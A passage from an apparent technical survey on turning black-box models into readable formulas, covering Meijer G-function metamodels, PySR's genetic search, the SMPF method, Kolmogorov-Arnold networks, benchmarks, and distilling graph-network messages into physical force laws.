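| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $\Gamma(1+b-a)\,x^b(1+x)^{a-b-1}$ |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | $x^{(b_1+b_2)/2}J_{b_1-b_2}(2\sqrt x)$ |

In these settings, it doesn't matter much if the descent stops slightly away from the exact parameter values, because a reader who sees $x^{0.000004}e^{-2.99x}$ can cross out the first factor.

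### The Symbolic Pursuit loop

Symbolic Pursuit adds one term at a time, so it has fewer parameters to tune at once. For each new term, it fits the weights, the G-function parameters and the multiplier $w$ to the residual (the part the formula has yet to explain) under each index setting, and keeps the setting that fits best. When it refits earlier terms, it leaves their index settings unchanged to save time, according to the supplement to *Learning outside the Black-Box*. With all five settings, a three-term formula takes 15 fits for new terms and three refits of earlier ones.

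The paper and its supplement describe the stopping rule differently. In the paper, the algorithm stops when the residual falls below a chosen threshold. In the supplement's pseudocode, it continues while the ratio of the new residual's size to the old one's stays below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.9, it stops as soon as a new term shrinks the residual by less than 10%, however large the remaining error is. This keeps the algorithm from adding useless terms indefinitely, but one unlucky search can end it early.

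In *Meijer-G Learning*, Michos (2021) rebuilt the method in Mathematica at a Wolfram summer school, using a 10% stopping rule. One of several practical problems was that refitting the earlier terms sometimes made the formula worse, which Michos attributes to the optimiser restarting from a random point instead of from the current parameters. When this happened, the program went back to the formula it had before adding the new term.

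The optimiser also sometimes returned a term with a very large multiplier $w$, even though a term with a much smaller $w$ fitted almost as well and was usually closer to the function that generated the data. Michos therefore multiplied each candidate's loss by its $w$ before comparing candidates, but only when the multipliers were large. Otherwise the rule would have favoured terms with a tiny $w$ and a very poor fit.

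### Why the fitted functions are rarely familiar

In the larger index settings, a near miss is much more damaging. Take the G-function that changes from $\ln(1+x)$ to $x/(1+x)$ as its last $b$, here called $\beta$, moves from 0 to 1. At $\beta=0.01$ it differs from the logarithm by less than 0.002 anywhere between 0 and 1, and its $R^2$ against the logarithm is above 0.9999. But the usual way to write it is

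$$\frac{x}{\Gamma(1.99)}\;{}_2F_1(1,1;\,1.99;\,-x)$$

where ${}_2F_1$ is Gauss's hypergeometric function, defined by an infinite series. Nobody would recognise a logarithm in it.

A better optimiser wouldn't solve this. A black-box neural network that has learned a logarithm from data only approximates it, so the closest G-function may be the one at $\beta=0.01$. The familiar functions here occur at single values of $\beta$. In settings with more parameters they can occupy curves or surfaces, for example wherever a certain $a$ equals a certain $b$, but a search over real numbers still has practically no chance of landing exactly on one.

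*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* shows what this looks like in practice. For the target $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$, Symbolic Pursuit returned

$$0.98\;G^{2,1}_{2,3}\left(0.24,\,-0.06;\;0.16,\,-0.47,\,0.43\mid z\right)$$

where $z$ is a weighted sum of the two features, with negative values replaced by zero. The paper could find no closed form for it. The two-term formula that *Learning outside the Black-Box* presents for a model of wine quality has the same problem, as neither of its functions seems to have a familiar expression.

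The fitted parameters in the exponential example are not close to those of an exponential. To get exactly $e^{-z}$ in this setting, $0.24$ and $0.43$ have to become equal so that their gamma functions cancel, $-0.06$ has to equal one of the first two $b$'s, and the other has to be zero. The nearest parameters that meet these conditions are 0.36 away. Near $z=0$, the fitted term behaves like $0.21z^{-0.47}$, which grows without limit, while the target never exceeds $e$.

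Clipping at zero is partly responsible. The sum $3x_1-x_2$ is negative in a sixth of the unit square, so a single term built on it gives the same output throughout that region, although the target there ranges from 1 to $e$. Reversing the signs would make the output constant over the other five sixths. One clipped term therefore can't equal this target, even with perfect optimisation, and the steep rise near zero may be a compromise resulting from this limit.

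### Snapping, cancelling and polynomials

The ball search in the 2019 algorithm is a form of snapping, moving the parameters to nearby values that give a familiar function. Taken literally, the search perturbs the parameters at random, which doesn't help because a random point in the ball is no more likely to have $\beta$ exactly 0 than the point where the descent stopped. A workable version has to round the parameters to a grid, such as the multiples of ½. This works perfectly for the logarithm above, where 0.01 rounds to 0.

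Rounding can also ruin the fit. In the exponential example, rounding to multiples of ½ gives $a=(0,0)$ and $b=(0,-\frac12,\frac12)$. No parameter moves by more than 0.24, but the term at $z=0.5$ changes from about 0.13 to $-0.43$. Any rounded formula therefore needs a new fidelity score, and the multiplier and scale factor probably need refitting. The four-function test offers little evidence for rounding, because its parameters were not rounded, as is clear from the leftover 0.000004 and 0.0003.

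Crabbe and colleagues propose a different remedy, a lasso penalty on the distance between parameters whose gamma functions could cancel. In the setting of the exponential example, the loss becomes

$$\text{mean squared error}+\lambda\left(|a_1-b_3|+|b_1-a_2|\right)$$

For the fitted term, the penalty is $\lambda(0.19+0.22)=0.41\lambda$. If both differences reach zero, the term simplifies to the readable formula $z^{b_2}e^{-z}$. The absolute values matter because their slope stays constant as the difference shrinks, so the minimum can lie exactly at zero. A squared penalty would make the differences small but not zero, and even a small difference keeps the term from simplifying to this formula.

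The penalty has two weaknesses. It compares the parameters in fixed pairs, so it does not account for $b_2=a_2$, which would cancel just as well. It also favors only equal parameters, whereas some familiar functions, such as the logarithm, need parameters that differ by a whole number. With $a=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,\beta)$, setting $\beta=0$ gives the logarithm and $\beta=1$ gives $x/(1+x)$, so the penalty $\lambda|1-\beta|$ favors $x/(1+x)$ over the logarithm.

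Crabbe and colleagues recommend the penalty only when the ordinary fit is unreadable, because the penalty reduces accuracy. They present no experiments with it. If the penalized fit is also unreadable, they suggest searching around the optimum for a readable approximation, which they leave to future work.

There is more evidence about polynomials. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* replaced the G-functions from Symbolic Pursuit with polynomials and compared the average $R^2$ before and after:

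| Target | With G-functions | With polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ | 0.958 | 0.953 |
| $\sin(x_1x_2)$ | 0.978 | 0.348 |
| $x_1x_2/(x_1^2+x_2)$ | 0.878 | 0.345 |
| $\operatorname{sinc}(x_1^2+x_2)$ | 0.937 | 0.932 |

The sinc function is a sine divided by its argument. The polynomial replacement barely changes the fit for two of the targets and ruins it for the other two. In the third row, the result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.807. A higher degree would probably help, but it would make the formula longer. Even with a perfect polynomial copy, readers could no longer see that the black box computes an exponential or a sine, and G-functions were chosen over splines to make that visible.

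### Starting points and running times

In 2019, two NeurIPS reviewers of Alaa and van der Schaar's paper questioned the optimisation. One saw no reason for the fitting problem to be convex, meaning free of inferior local minima where descent can get stuck, and asked why the method didn't use a global search. The other asked how much the results varied between runs.

Later tests suggest that the variation can be large, at least for Symbolic Pursuit. On the four-feature function $e^{-2x_1+x_2+3x_3-3x_4}$, *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* reports an $R^2$ of $-0.008$ with the program's default random seed and 0.649 with another. On $\sin(x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4)$, Symbolic Pursuit scored $-0.10$, but it scored 0.95 with two more features inside the sine. A harder function shouldn't be easier to fit, and the paper suggests that the starting point is responsible.

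The 2019 method did worse. Besides the two functions discussed earlier, it scored $-5.46$ on $x_1x_2/(x_1^2+x_2)$ and $-0.26$ on $\operatorname{sinc}(x_1^2+x_2)$, far below the 0.999 it reached on functions of one feature. These tests come from the developers of a competing method, who may have put less effort into tuning rival methods. Still, users of either method should run it from several starting points and keep the most faithful result.

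Michos tried both local and global search and made local search the default because it tended to be faster and give better results, so switching to global search may not solve the problem.

Restarts are also slow. According to *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, evaluating a G-function takes about 1 to 4 seconds, depending on the indices. At that rate, the 2019 form for ten features, with its 55 functions, would need between one and four minutes to compute its outputs once. For a neural network trained on yacht-hydrodynamics data, Symbolic Pursuit took 215 minutes on a personal computer, while the paper's own method, which uses ordinary functions such as exponentials and sines, took 45. A 215-minute run allows between 3,200 and 12,900 evaluations, which isn't many for a search that estimates its gradients numerically, because each gradient takes at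 least one extra evaluation per parameter.

Computing the loss numerically can be inaccurate as well as slow. Crabbe and colleagues compared the exact loss for $x^be^{-x}$ with the loss computed by mpmath, their numerical library, and found that the computed loss becomes untrustworthy as $b$ approaches the region where the true loss is infinite. They advise approaching the optimum from above.

### Software and later uses

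The code for both methods is public, but the 2019 code looks more like a record of the experiments than a maintained package. Ecosyste.ms' *Symbolic-Metamodeling*, an undated catalogue entry for the repository, describes a set of Jupyter notebooks with 14 dependencies, one open issue and no changes for more than four years. It lists no licence, so it is unclear whether others may reuse the code. Symbolic Pursuit has its own repository.

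Besides the COVID-19 study, G-function metamodels have been used in wireless security. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Adversarial Learning Framework on Physical Layer Key Generation*, considered two radio users who derive a shared secret key from the random properties of the channel between them. An attacker can place a panel of controllable reflectors between them, so that the signals travel through a channel the attacker knows, and then reconstruct the key. In earlier work, the attacker's keys matched the real ones about 90% of the time.

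Wei and colleagues trained a neural network for each of two users to turn the signals that user sent and received into a number that would match the other user's. They trained a third network, as the attacker, to reproduce that number, which pushed the first two towards features that the attacker couldn't learn. They then fitted G-function metamodels to find the dominant terms in the most important neurons, and used those terms to guide the design of explicit formulas by hand. In simulations, the users' keys matched at a high rate with both the networks and the formulas, and an attacker who knew the formulas couldn't reconstruct the keys.

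This approach avoids much of the naming problem. If a G-function is close to a product or a square, an engineer who only wants a hint about which terms matter can treat it as one, then write down the exact product or square and test it separately.

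## Building the formula from familiar functions

The user lists functions and operations that readers will understand, and a program looks for the combination that most closely matches the black box. The formula is built from familiar functions, so it doesn't have to be converted into them afterward. The program has to try out different structures, because gradient descent alone can't move in small steps from a sine to an exponential when the list has nothing in between.

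### How PySR searches

Most such programs use genetic programming. A good example is PySR, the search program inside SymTorch. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR in detail.

Suppose the black box computes the cardiovascular formula, and the user allows the four arithmetic operations, the exponential and the sine. Written as $x_1x_2(1-x_2/e^{x_1})$, the formula has ten nodes. With two features and constants as leaves, these operations give about 37 million trees of ten nodes and about $4\times10^{16}$ of twenty, not counting the choice of values for the constants.

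PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each. The first formulas are random and have only three nodes, such as $3.2+x_1$. PySR chooses a parent by tournament. It draws 12 formulas at random from one population and takes the best with probability 0.9, the second best with probability 0.09, and so on. It then copies the winner and mutates the copy. A mutation may rescale a constant, swap one operation for another, add a node, or replace a whole branch with a single constant or feature. About one time in a hundred, PySR instead performs crossover, running two tournaments and exchanging branches between the winners. New formulas replace the oldest members of the population rather than the worst, so that descendants of one early success don't fill the population.

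PySR may reject a mutation that makes the fit worse. Apart from an adjustment for size, it keeps such a mutation with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/(0.1\,T)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase in the loss and the "temperature" $T$ falls from 1 to 0 during each round. A mutation that raises the loss by 0.05 survives 61% of the time at the start of a round, but only 0.7% of the time once $T$ has fallen to 0.1. (Cranmer's text calls this the probability of rejection, but the pseudocode uses it as the probability of acceptance, which is the version that makes sense.) The adjustment for size favours sizes that have recently been rare, so the search keeps exploring both short and long formulas.

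After each round of mutations (300,000 by default), PySR simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser. Simplifying more often would harm the search by removing redundant expressions that could mutate into useful ones. For example, $x\cdot x-x\cdot x$ equals zero, but a single mutation turns it into $x\cdot x-x\cdot y$. After the simplification and tuning, some formulas migrate between populations, and PySR puts a few of the best formulas found so far back into the populations.

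The search works well when partial versions of the right formula already fit well. This is true of the cardiovascular formula:

| Formula | Nodes | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.64\,x_1x_2$ | 5 | 0.92 |
| $x_1x_2(1-x_2/2.08)$ | 9 | 0.97 |
| $x_1x_2(1-x_2/e^{x_1})$ | 10 | 1 |

The last step only has to replace the constant 2.08 with $e^{x_1}$. PySR returns a list like this one, with the most accurate formula of each size, and suggests one that balances error against size.

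### What the list of operations rules in and out

PySR lets users supply any function of one or two numbers as an operation, including functions with jumps. This fills two gaps that the G-function methods left. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ takes only seven nodes. Cranmer gives the example of an operator $\operatorname{cond}(x,y)$ that returns 0 if $x$ is negative and $y$ otherwise. The term $\operatorname{cond}(x_1-0.5,\,0.3)$ adds 0.3 to the predicted risk when the first feature is at least 0.5, so it could describe a large jump in a decision tree's predictions. Users can also forbid combinations, such as a sine inside another sine.

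A missing operation can be hard to notice. Without the exponential, a search on the cardiovascular example might return

$$x_1x_2\left(1-\frac{x_2}{1+1.5x_1}\right)$$

which has an $R^2$ of 0.998. The fit gives no hint that the black box contains an exponential.

Adding every possible function to the library isn't a solution either. Makke and Chawla fitted weighted sums of library functions to 20 points from simple polynomials. With the powers from $x$ to $x^9$ in the library, they recovered the polynomials exactly. When they added the sine, cosine, tangent, exponential and sigmoid, they got only approximations. This is probably because, between $-1$ and 1, a sine is almost identical to a sum of the powers already in the library, so replacing one with the other barely changes the fit.

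### Why no search comes with a guarantee

Genetic search may miss the best formula, and there is probably no fast method that always finds it. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that symbolic regression is at least as hard as a known hard problem by turning that problem into symbolic regression.

Finding the best formula is computationally hard even for a single data point when addition is the only operation allowed. Every formula is then a sum of features, possibly with repeats. With features $x_1=6$, $x_2=9$ and $x_3=20$, the formula $x_1+x_1+x_1+x_1+x_3$ exactly fits an output of 44, but no formula fits an output of 43. Deciding whether a sum of given numbers, with repeats allowed, can equal a target is the unbounded subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. An algorithm that always found the best formula in polynomial time would therefore solve every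 problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Symbolic regression remains NP-hard when the formula can include constants. Virgolin and Pissis show this by adding a second data point where all the features and the output are zero, which forces the constant to be zero. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also proved NP-hardness in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, using a problem about finding trees of low total weight in a network.

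The hardness result is less discouraging for metamodels because its proof relies on a fixed data set, whereas someone with query access can choose the inputs. If the black box is a sum of repeated features, setting $x_1$ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the number of times $x_1$ occurs, so three queries solve the example above. Finding the short formulas people want may also be easier than the worst case. But Virgolin and Pissis note that existing exact algorithms cover only a small part of the space of formulas and the other algorithms are heuristics, so a failed search doesn't prove that no good formula exists.

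### Trees with a fixed shape

*Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* makes the search smaller by fixing most of the tree's shape. Its method, SMPF, uses a simplified version of Kolmogorov's formula:

$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}h_i\left(\sum_{j\in N_i}g_{ij}(x_j)\right)$$

The tree has three layers: the features, $L$ middle nodes and the output. Each middle node connects to a subset $N_i$ of the features, and $L$ is smaller than the $2d+1$ in Kolmogorov's theorem. Unlike in an ordinary expression tree, the functions are on the edges, and the nodes only add. Every edge has one of five primitives with adjustable constants:

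$$ax^3+bx^2+cx+d,\quad ae^{-bx},\quad a\sin(bx+c),\quad a\ln(bx+c),\quad \frac{ax}{bx^2+cx+d}$$

This form can express products of any number of positive features. For example, $x_1x_2x_3=e^{\ln x_1+\ln x_2+\ln x_3}$ needs one middle node and four edges. The cardiovascular formula is harder to express because the decomposition given earlier needs $\ln x_1-x_1$ on a single edge, and none of the five primitives equals that.

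SMPF begins with $M$ random trees. It connects each middle node to each feature with a fixed probability, makes sure that no feature is left out, and assigns a random primitive to every edge. Each round then has three steps. First, gradient descent takes $k$ steps on the constants of every tree. Second, the program scores each tree by

$$\text{mean squared error}+\lambda E$$

where $E$ is the number of edges, and keeps the $s$ best. With $\lambda=0.001$, an extra edge has to reduce the error by more than 0.001 to be worthwhile. Third, the survivors produce enough offspring to bring the population back to $M$. In a crossover, a tree receives a middle node from another survivor, together with all its edges. In a mutation, an edge changes to a different primitive with new random constants, or disappears. The other edges keep their trained constants, so the next generation doesn't start from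 scratch.

These rules limit the search. Mutations can delete edges but not add them, so new connections come only from other trees. Crossover swaps one middle node for another, so the number of middle nodes in a tree never changes. The penalty also treats all edges alike, although a cubic with four constants is harder to read than an exponential with two.

### The comparison on functions of two features

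The paper compares SMPF with four other methods: the 2019 method, Symbolic Pursuit, a version of Symbolic Pursuit that replaces the G-functions with polynomials, and gplearn. The table shows the average $R^2$, with the mean squared error in brackets.

| Method | $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$ | $\sin(x_1x_2)$ | $\frac{x_1x_2}{x_1^2+x_2}$ | $\operatorname{sinc}(x_1^2+x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPF | 0.996 (0.001) | 0.962 (0.012) | 0.895 (0.002) | 0.952 (0.004) |
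| 2019 method | 0.273 (0.174) | $-2.039$ (0.126) | $-5.461$ (0.108) | $-0.263$ (0.193) |
| Symbolic Pursuit | 0.958 (0.009) | 0.978 (0.0008) | 0.878 (0.002) | 0.937 (0.009) |
| With polynomials | 0.953 (0.009) | 0.348 (0.024) | 0.345 (0.011) | 0.932 (0.010) |
| gplearn | 0.658 (0.078) | 0.988 (0.0004) | 0.256 (0.012) | 0.886 (0.016) |

SMPF has the best $R^2$ on three of the four functions, though its lead over Symbolic Pursuit is small. Its reported mean squared error of 0.012 on $\sin(x_1x_2)$ must be a misprint. The variance of this function over the unit square is 0.041, so that error would mean an $R^2$ of about 0.71. The reported $R^2$ of 0.962 corresponds to an error of about 0.0016.

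gplearn's win on $\sin(x_1x_2)$ is less impressive than it looks. The plain product $x_1x_2$, with no sine at all, has an $R^2$ of 0.987 and an error of 0.0005 on this target, almost exactly gplearn's scores. So gplearn may simply have returned the product. That would fit the 2019 paper, where all of gplearn's formulas used only the four arithmetic operations. Missing operations may also explain its poor score on the exponential, but not its 0.256 on the ratio in the third column. Arithmetic expresses that ratio exactly in nine nodes, and the search didn't find it. gplearn lets users add operations, and a longer search might have helped as well, so these scores are a weak argument against genetic search in general.

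The tests also provide little evidence about SMPF's genetic search. Every tree had one middle node and three edges, which allows only $5^3=125$ structures. With 20 trees per generation, 16 of them new, and up to 30 rounds, the program could examine about 500 trees, so it could easily have tried every structure instead.

SMPF's formula for the exponential was

$$0.854\exp\left(-2.438\sin(1.371x_1-0.0318)+\frac{0.684x_2}{0.016x_2^2+0.204x_2+0.426}\right)$$

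The paper counts this as identifying the functional form, and the outer function is an exponential, as it should be. But the search space also contained the exact formula, which has a straight line (a cubic whose other coefficients are zero) on each inner edge, and the search returned a sine and a fraction instead. At $x_1=x_2=1$ the returned formula gives 0.23, while the target is 0.14.

Such substitutions can be misleading. In a test on the three-feature function $e^{-3x_1+x_2+x_3^2}$, SMPF again found the outer exponential and reached an $R^2$ of 0.958, but it replaced $x_3^2$ with $1.27\sin(0.97x_3+0.05)$. The slope of $x_3^2$ rises from 0 to 2 across the interval, while the slope of the sine falls from 1.23 to 0.64. A reader would conclude that the effect of the third feature levels off, when it actually accelerates.

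### Why the 2019 method looked so much better in 2019

Alaa and van der Schaar reported an $R^2$ of 0.999 for all four of their one-feature functions with closed-form expressions, but the same method scored between $-5.46$ and 0.27 here. Several differences probably contributed to the gap.

With one feature, the metamodel is a single G-function and needs no decomposition. With two features, it is a sum of three G-functions, which gradient descent has to tune together using rough approximations of the derivatives.

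All three functions must also share the same indices. In 2019 the method recovered three functions with different values of $q-p$: 1 for the exponential, 0 for the rational function and 2 for the Bessel function. So the tests apparently used different indices for different functions, which is easy when the answer is known in advance, but users with a real black box don't know it.

The limits of the 2019 form explain only part of the gap, since the method also failed on $\sin(x_1x_2)$, which the form can express. The 2023 results come from a competing team, but they are closer to what a metamodel has to do, because almost every black box of interest has more than one feature.

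### More features and real black boxes

SMPF performed fairly well on functions of four, six and eight features. On three functions with an outer sine, its $R^2$ was 0.95 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for gplearn. Symbolic Pursuit was better than SMPF on all three ratios, scoring 0.78 to 0.88 against 0.72 to 0.79, while gplearn scored 0.12 or less.

On the exponentials, SMPF scored 0.979 with four features, far higher than the other methods. The results for six and eight features are doubtful. With six, SMPF and Symbolic Pursuit have similar mean squared errors (0.174 and 0.198) but very different $R^2$ values (0.953 and 0.432). The 0.174 and both of SMPF's eight-feature scores also appear under other methods in the two-feature results, with identical standard deviations, so they may be copying errors.

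The differences are much smaller for black boxes trained on real data. For a neural network trained to predict the resistance of yachts, SMPF had an $R^2$ of 0.993 against the network and Symbolic Pursuit had 0.978. For a network trained on building-energy data, Symbolic Pursuit had 0.996, SMPF 0.970 and gplearn 0.933. Networks trained on real data may be smoother than the test functions, so that many different formulas fit them well. A formula can also be more accurate than the model it copies. A support vector machine trained on the yacht data had an $R^2$ of 0.781 against the true values, and SMPF's formula for it had 0.829. The paper suggests that the black box had overfitted and that the simpler formula had not.

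The choice of primitives matters more than the paper claims. The paper repeated its two-feature tests with two other sets of primitives and concluded that the results don't depend much on the set. But without sine among the primitives, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.840 on $\sin(x_1x_2)$ and from 0.952 to 0.876 on the sinc function.

### Turning a Kolmogorov-Arnold network into a formula

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network also puts functions of one variable on its edges, but it learns them as splines, so one can choose the familiar functions after training. One can plot each spline, compare it with a library of functions, and replace it with the best fit, usually with adjustable constants that scale and shift the function's input and output. If the black box is another kind of model, one can first train a Kolmogorov-Arnold network on its outputs.

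*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) applies the usual steps to a scientific problem. The researchers removed edges with little influence, fitted library functions to the remaining splines, and accepted any function with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. They considered this cutoff the best compromise between interpretability and reliability, and deliberately allowed approximate forms.

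A cutoff of 0.9 is very permissive. On the interval from 0 to 1, a straight line fits $x^2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A network that computes a product can do so with two squares, as $\frac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\frac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. For independent, uniformly distributed features, a straight line also fits the first square with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A user who prefers the simplest acceptable function would then obtain

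$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{5}{24}-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

This formula has an $R^2$ of 0.95 against the product, but it gives $-0.21$ where both features are zero, and its interaction between the features is half as strong as the true one. In deeper networks, an error on one edge also changes the inputs of later edges, so functions that each fit their own spline well can still combine into a poor formula. Anyone who converts a network should therefore measure the fidelity of the whole formula, and preferably refit its constants after each replacement. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) is one attempt to make the conversion more robust.

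*Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces the fixed library with a multimodal language model, which suggests formulas for each edge's function from a plot of it. The paper notes that a network that can only add has to express some elementary operations in a cumbersome way. For example, it may express a product using two squares, which the reader then has to recognize as a product. According to the paper, straight-line edge functions are a useful sign that a network has too many layers.

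Another option is to build the named functions into the network before training. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, study networks that alternate between fractions of polynomials, which can express multiplication and division directly, and user-chosen functions such as sines and exponentials. They prove that if such a network can express the physical law behind the measurements, the method recovers a law consistent with the measurements in the limit of complete, noiseless data. If only one law fits, the method recovers that one.

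Metamodels nearly meet the condition about data, because queries to a black box have no noise and can cover any input. The condition about the law is harder to meet, because a trained neural network computes an approximation to a law, and that approximation usually has no short exact formula. The theorem also concerns the best solution to the fitting problem, which gradient descent may not find.

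### Benchmarks

SRBench is the standard benchmark for symbolic regression. It contains 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). In Virgolin and Pissis's summary of SRBench's early results, the genetic program Operon found the most accurate formulas, and GP-GOMEA, which Virgolin helped develop, was best at finding simple, reasonably accurate ones.

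Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench in *Call for Action* (2025). They also asked the field to standardise tuning, computing resources and running conditions, which suggests that small differences between methods in earlier comparisons deserve little trust. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports two further criticisms, that averages over many problems hide large differences between methods and that the physics problems draw their inputs uniformly, unlike real measurements. Uniform inputs are less of a concern for a metamodel, since Alaa and van der Schaar's method also samples uniformly. Reported formula sizes are also hard to compare, because SRBench lets each program use its own definition of complexity.

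Cranmer built a smaller benchmark from nine laws that scientists first found in data, such as Kepler's third law and Hubble's law. Each program had up to an hour on eight cores and five attempts per law. An attempt counted as a success if the correct law appeared anywhere in the program's list of formulas.

| Program | Correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| PySR | 35 |
| DSR | 22 |
| Operon | 9 |
| QLattice | 5 |
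| EQL | 0 |
| SR-Transformer | 0 |

PySR found seven of the nine laws in every attempt, and no program found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. Cranmer, who wrote PySR, judged the formulas by eye and acknowledges that the other programs may have run less smoothly on an unfamiliar system. DSR crashed or returned nothing usable in many of its attempts. The data were also noisy, so the task differed from copying a black box.

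The last two programs in the table are neural networks, and SR-Transformer had been trained on billions of synthetic formulas. Their failure in 2023 is weak evidence about current language models, which can query a black box and revise a formula based on the results. The most relevant evidence on current models is Liu and Yang's audit with GPT-6 Astra. The audited models had more features than any used to test SMPF, but the comparison was only with an analyst's formula, not with PySR or another search program.

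### What speaks for each family

For most black boxes with a few features, a general tree search such as PySR is the best starting point. It can use any operation the readers know, including sigmoids and thresholds, and it returns formulas of several sizes. The black box has to be run only once, because the search can reuse the stored outputs for every candidate. With more features, the number of possible trees grows quickly, and the user may have to select features first.

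SMPF makes more sense when the user has reason to expect one outer function applied to a sum of separate effects. Logistic regression and many risk scores have this structure. Gradient descent can then tune many constants at once, and the user can check whether simpler primitives on the inner edges fit equally well.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network is useful when nobody knows which functions to put on the list. Plots of its splines show the shapes that the formula needs. Instead of converting the splines to symbolic functions, the user can list functions with those shapes and give the list to PySR.

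G-functions are worth using in fewer cases. They can produce a special function that nobody thought to include, as the 2019 method did with the Bessel function. This is a real advantage in physics, particularly for functions of a single variable. In medicine, few readers would accept a Bessel function, so the chance of finding one doesn't justify the slow fitting and unnamed results.

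## Distilling parts of a neural network

The methods described so far need only a black box's inputs and outputs. With access to the network itself, one can also fit formulas to its parts. A network is a chain of smaller functions, and running it on sample data produces the inputs and outputs of each one. One can record these for a single component, fit a formula to them with a program such as PySR, and replace the component with the formula. The rest of the network then runs as before, and can continue training with the formula in place.

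### Why smaller pieces are easier to search

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, introduced this approach as a way to make large problems searchable. They give the example of a quantity $z$ that depends on 100 successive measurements of five numbers each:

$$z=\left(\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(e^{x_{j,3}}+\cos 2x_{j,1}\right)\right)^2$$

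Ordinary symbolic regression is infeasible with 500 inputs. Suppose we know that the relationship has the form $z=a\left(\sum_j b(x_j)\right)$, and that there are $N=10^9$ candidate formulas for each of $a$ and $b$. A search that can only compare complete formulas with $z$ has to consider all $N^2=10^{18}$ pairs. At a million pairs per second, this would take about 32,000 years.

Alternatively, we can first train a network of the same form, with one small network for $a$ and another for $b$, using gradient descent to tune both together. The recordings then give two separate regression problems with $2N$ candidates in total, which the same program could check in 33 minutes.

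Real search programs don't check every candidate, so the actual saving will differ. The saving also depends on whether the network has learned a $b$ that a short formula can describe, which depends largely on the network's architecture.

### Recovering force laws

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting objects. In a graph network for moving particles, the component $b$ takes the properties of two particles, such as positions and masses, and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and the component $a$ turns the sum and the particle's own properties into a predicted acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since the forces between pairs of particles add up to produce each particle's acceleration.

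The training data contain only accelerations, so nothing tells the network that its messages should be forces. A short argument shows why they may be anyway. Ignore the masses, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. If a particle receives a single message $e_1$, then $a(e_1)$ must equal the corresponding force $F_1$. If it receives two messages, then

$$a(e_1+e_2)=F_1+F_2=a(e_1)+a(e_2)$$

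So $a$ is linear. If a message has as many components as the force (two in a plane, three in space), $a$ is normally invertible, and each message is the force multiplied by a matrix. If a message has 100 components, many different messages give the same force, and the messages needn't resemble it.

Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulations of four or eight particles with known forces. They constrained the messages in different ways and then ran symbolic regression on the most important message component. The table shows how often this recovered the right form. Their column covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The other column comes from *SymTorch*, which repeated the experiment in two dimensions. It scored both message components for each law and accepted some forms with small flaws, such as an extra constant.

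| Messages | Cranmer and colleagues | *SymTorch* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 components, no constraint | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| As many components as dimensions | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 components, penalty on their size | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 noisy components, penalty on information | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 100 components, gradually pruned | not tested | 8 of 8 |

For particles joined by springs of length 1, the network with the size penalty gave the message

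$$0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y-\frac{0.60\,\Delta x+1.37\,\Delta y}{r}-0.0025$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the differences in position and $r$ is the distance. This is almost exactly $(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)(r-1)/r$. The two components of a spring's force are proportional to $\Delta x(r-1)/r$ and $\Delta y(r-1)/r$, so the message is a weighted sum of them, as the argument predicts.

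Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how readable their messages are. On the same springs, the unconstrained network had a test error of 0.047, compared with 0.045 for the network with the size penalty. But a weighted sum of the true force components explained only 3% of the variation in the unconstrained network's messages and practically all of it in the penalized network's.

Pruning switches off the message components that vary least until the number left matches the dimension of the system. *SymTorch* presents this as a way to avoid needing to know the dimension in advance. But as described, pruning has to stop at that dimension, so someone still has to supply or estimate it.

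Even a successful recovery leaves some ambiguity. The formulas for forces that fall off as $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ omit the mass of the receiving particle. *SymTorch* explains that the first component can compute accelerations directly, so the second doesn't need to divide by the mass, and the predictions are the same. The formula therefore correctly describes what the first component computes, but a physicist who took it for the force law would be wrong by a factor of the mass.

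The size penalty failed for charged particles in both two and three dimensions. Cranmer and colleagues had more success with an architecture in which $b$ outputs a single number, the energy of a pair, and the network derives the motion from the total energy. The search then found $0.0019\,q_1q_2/r$, the correct form, plus terms that don't depend on position and so don't affect the motion.

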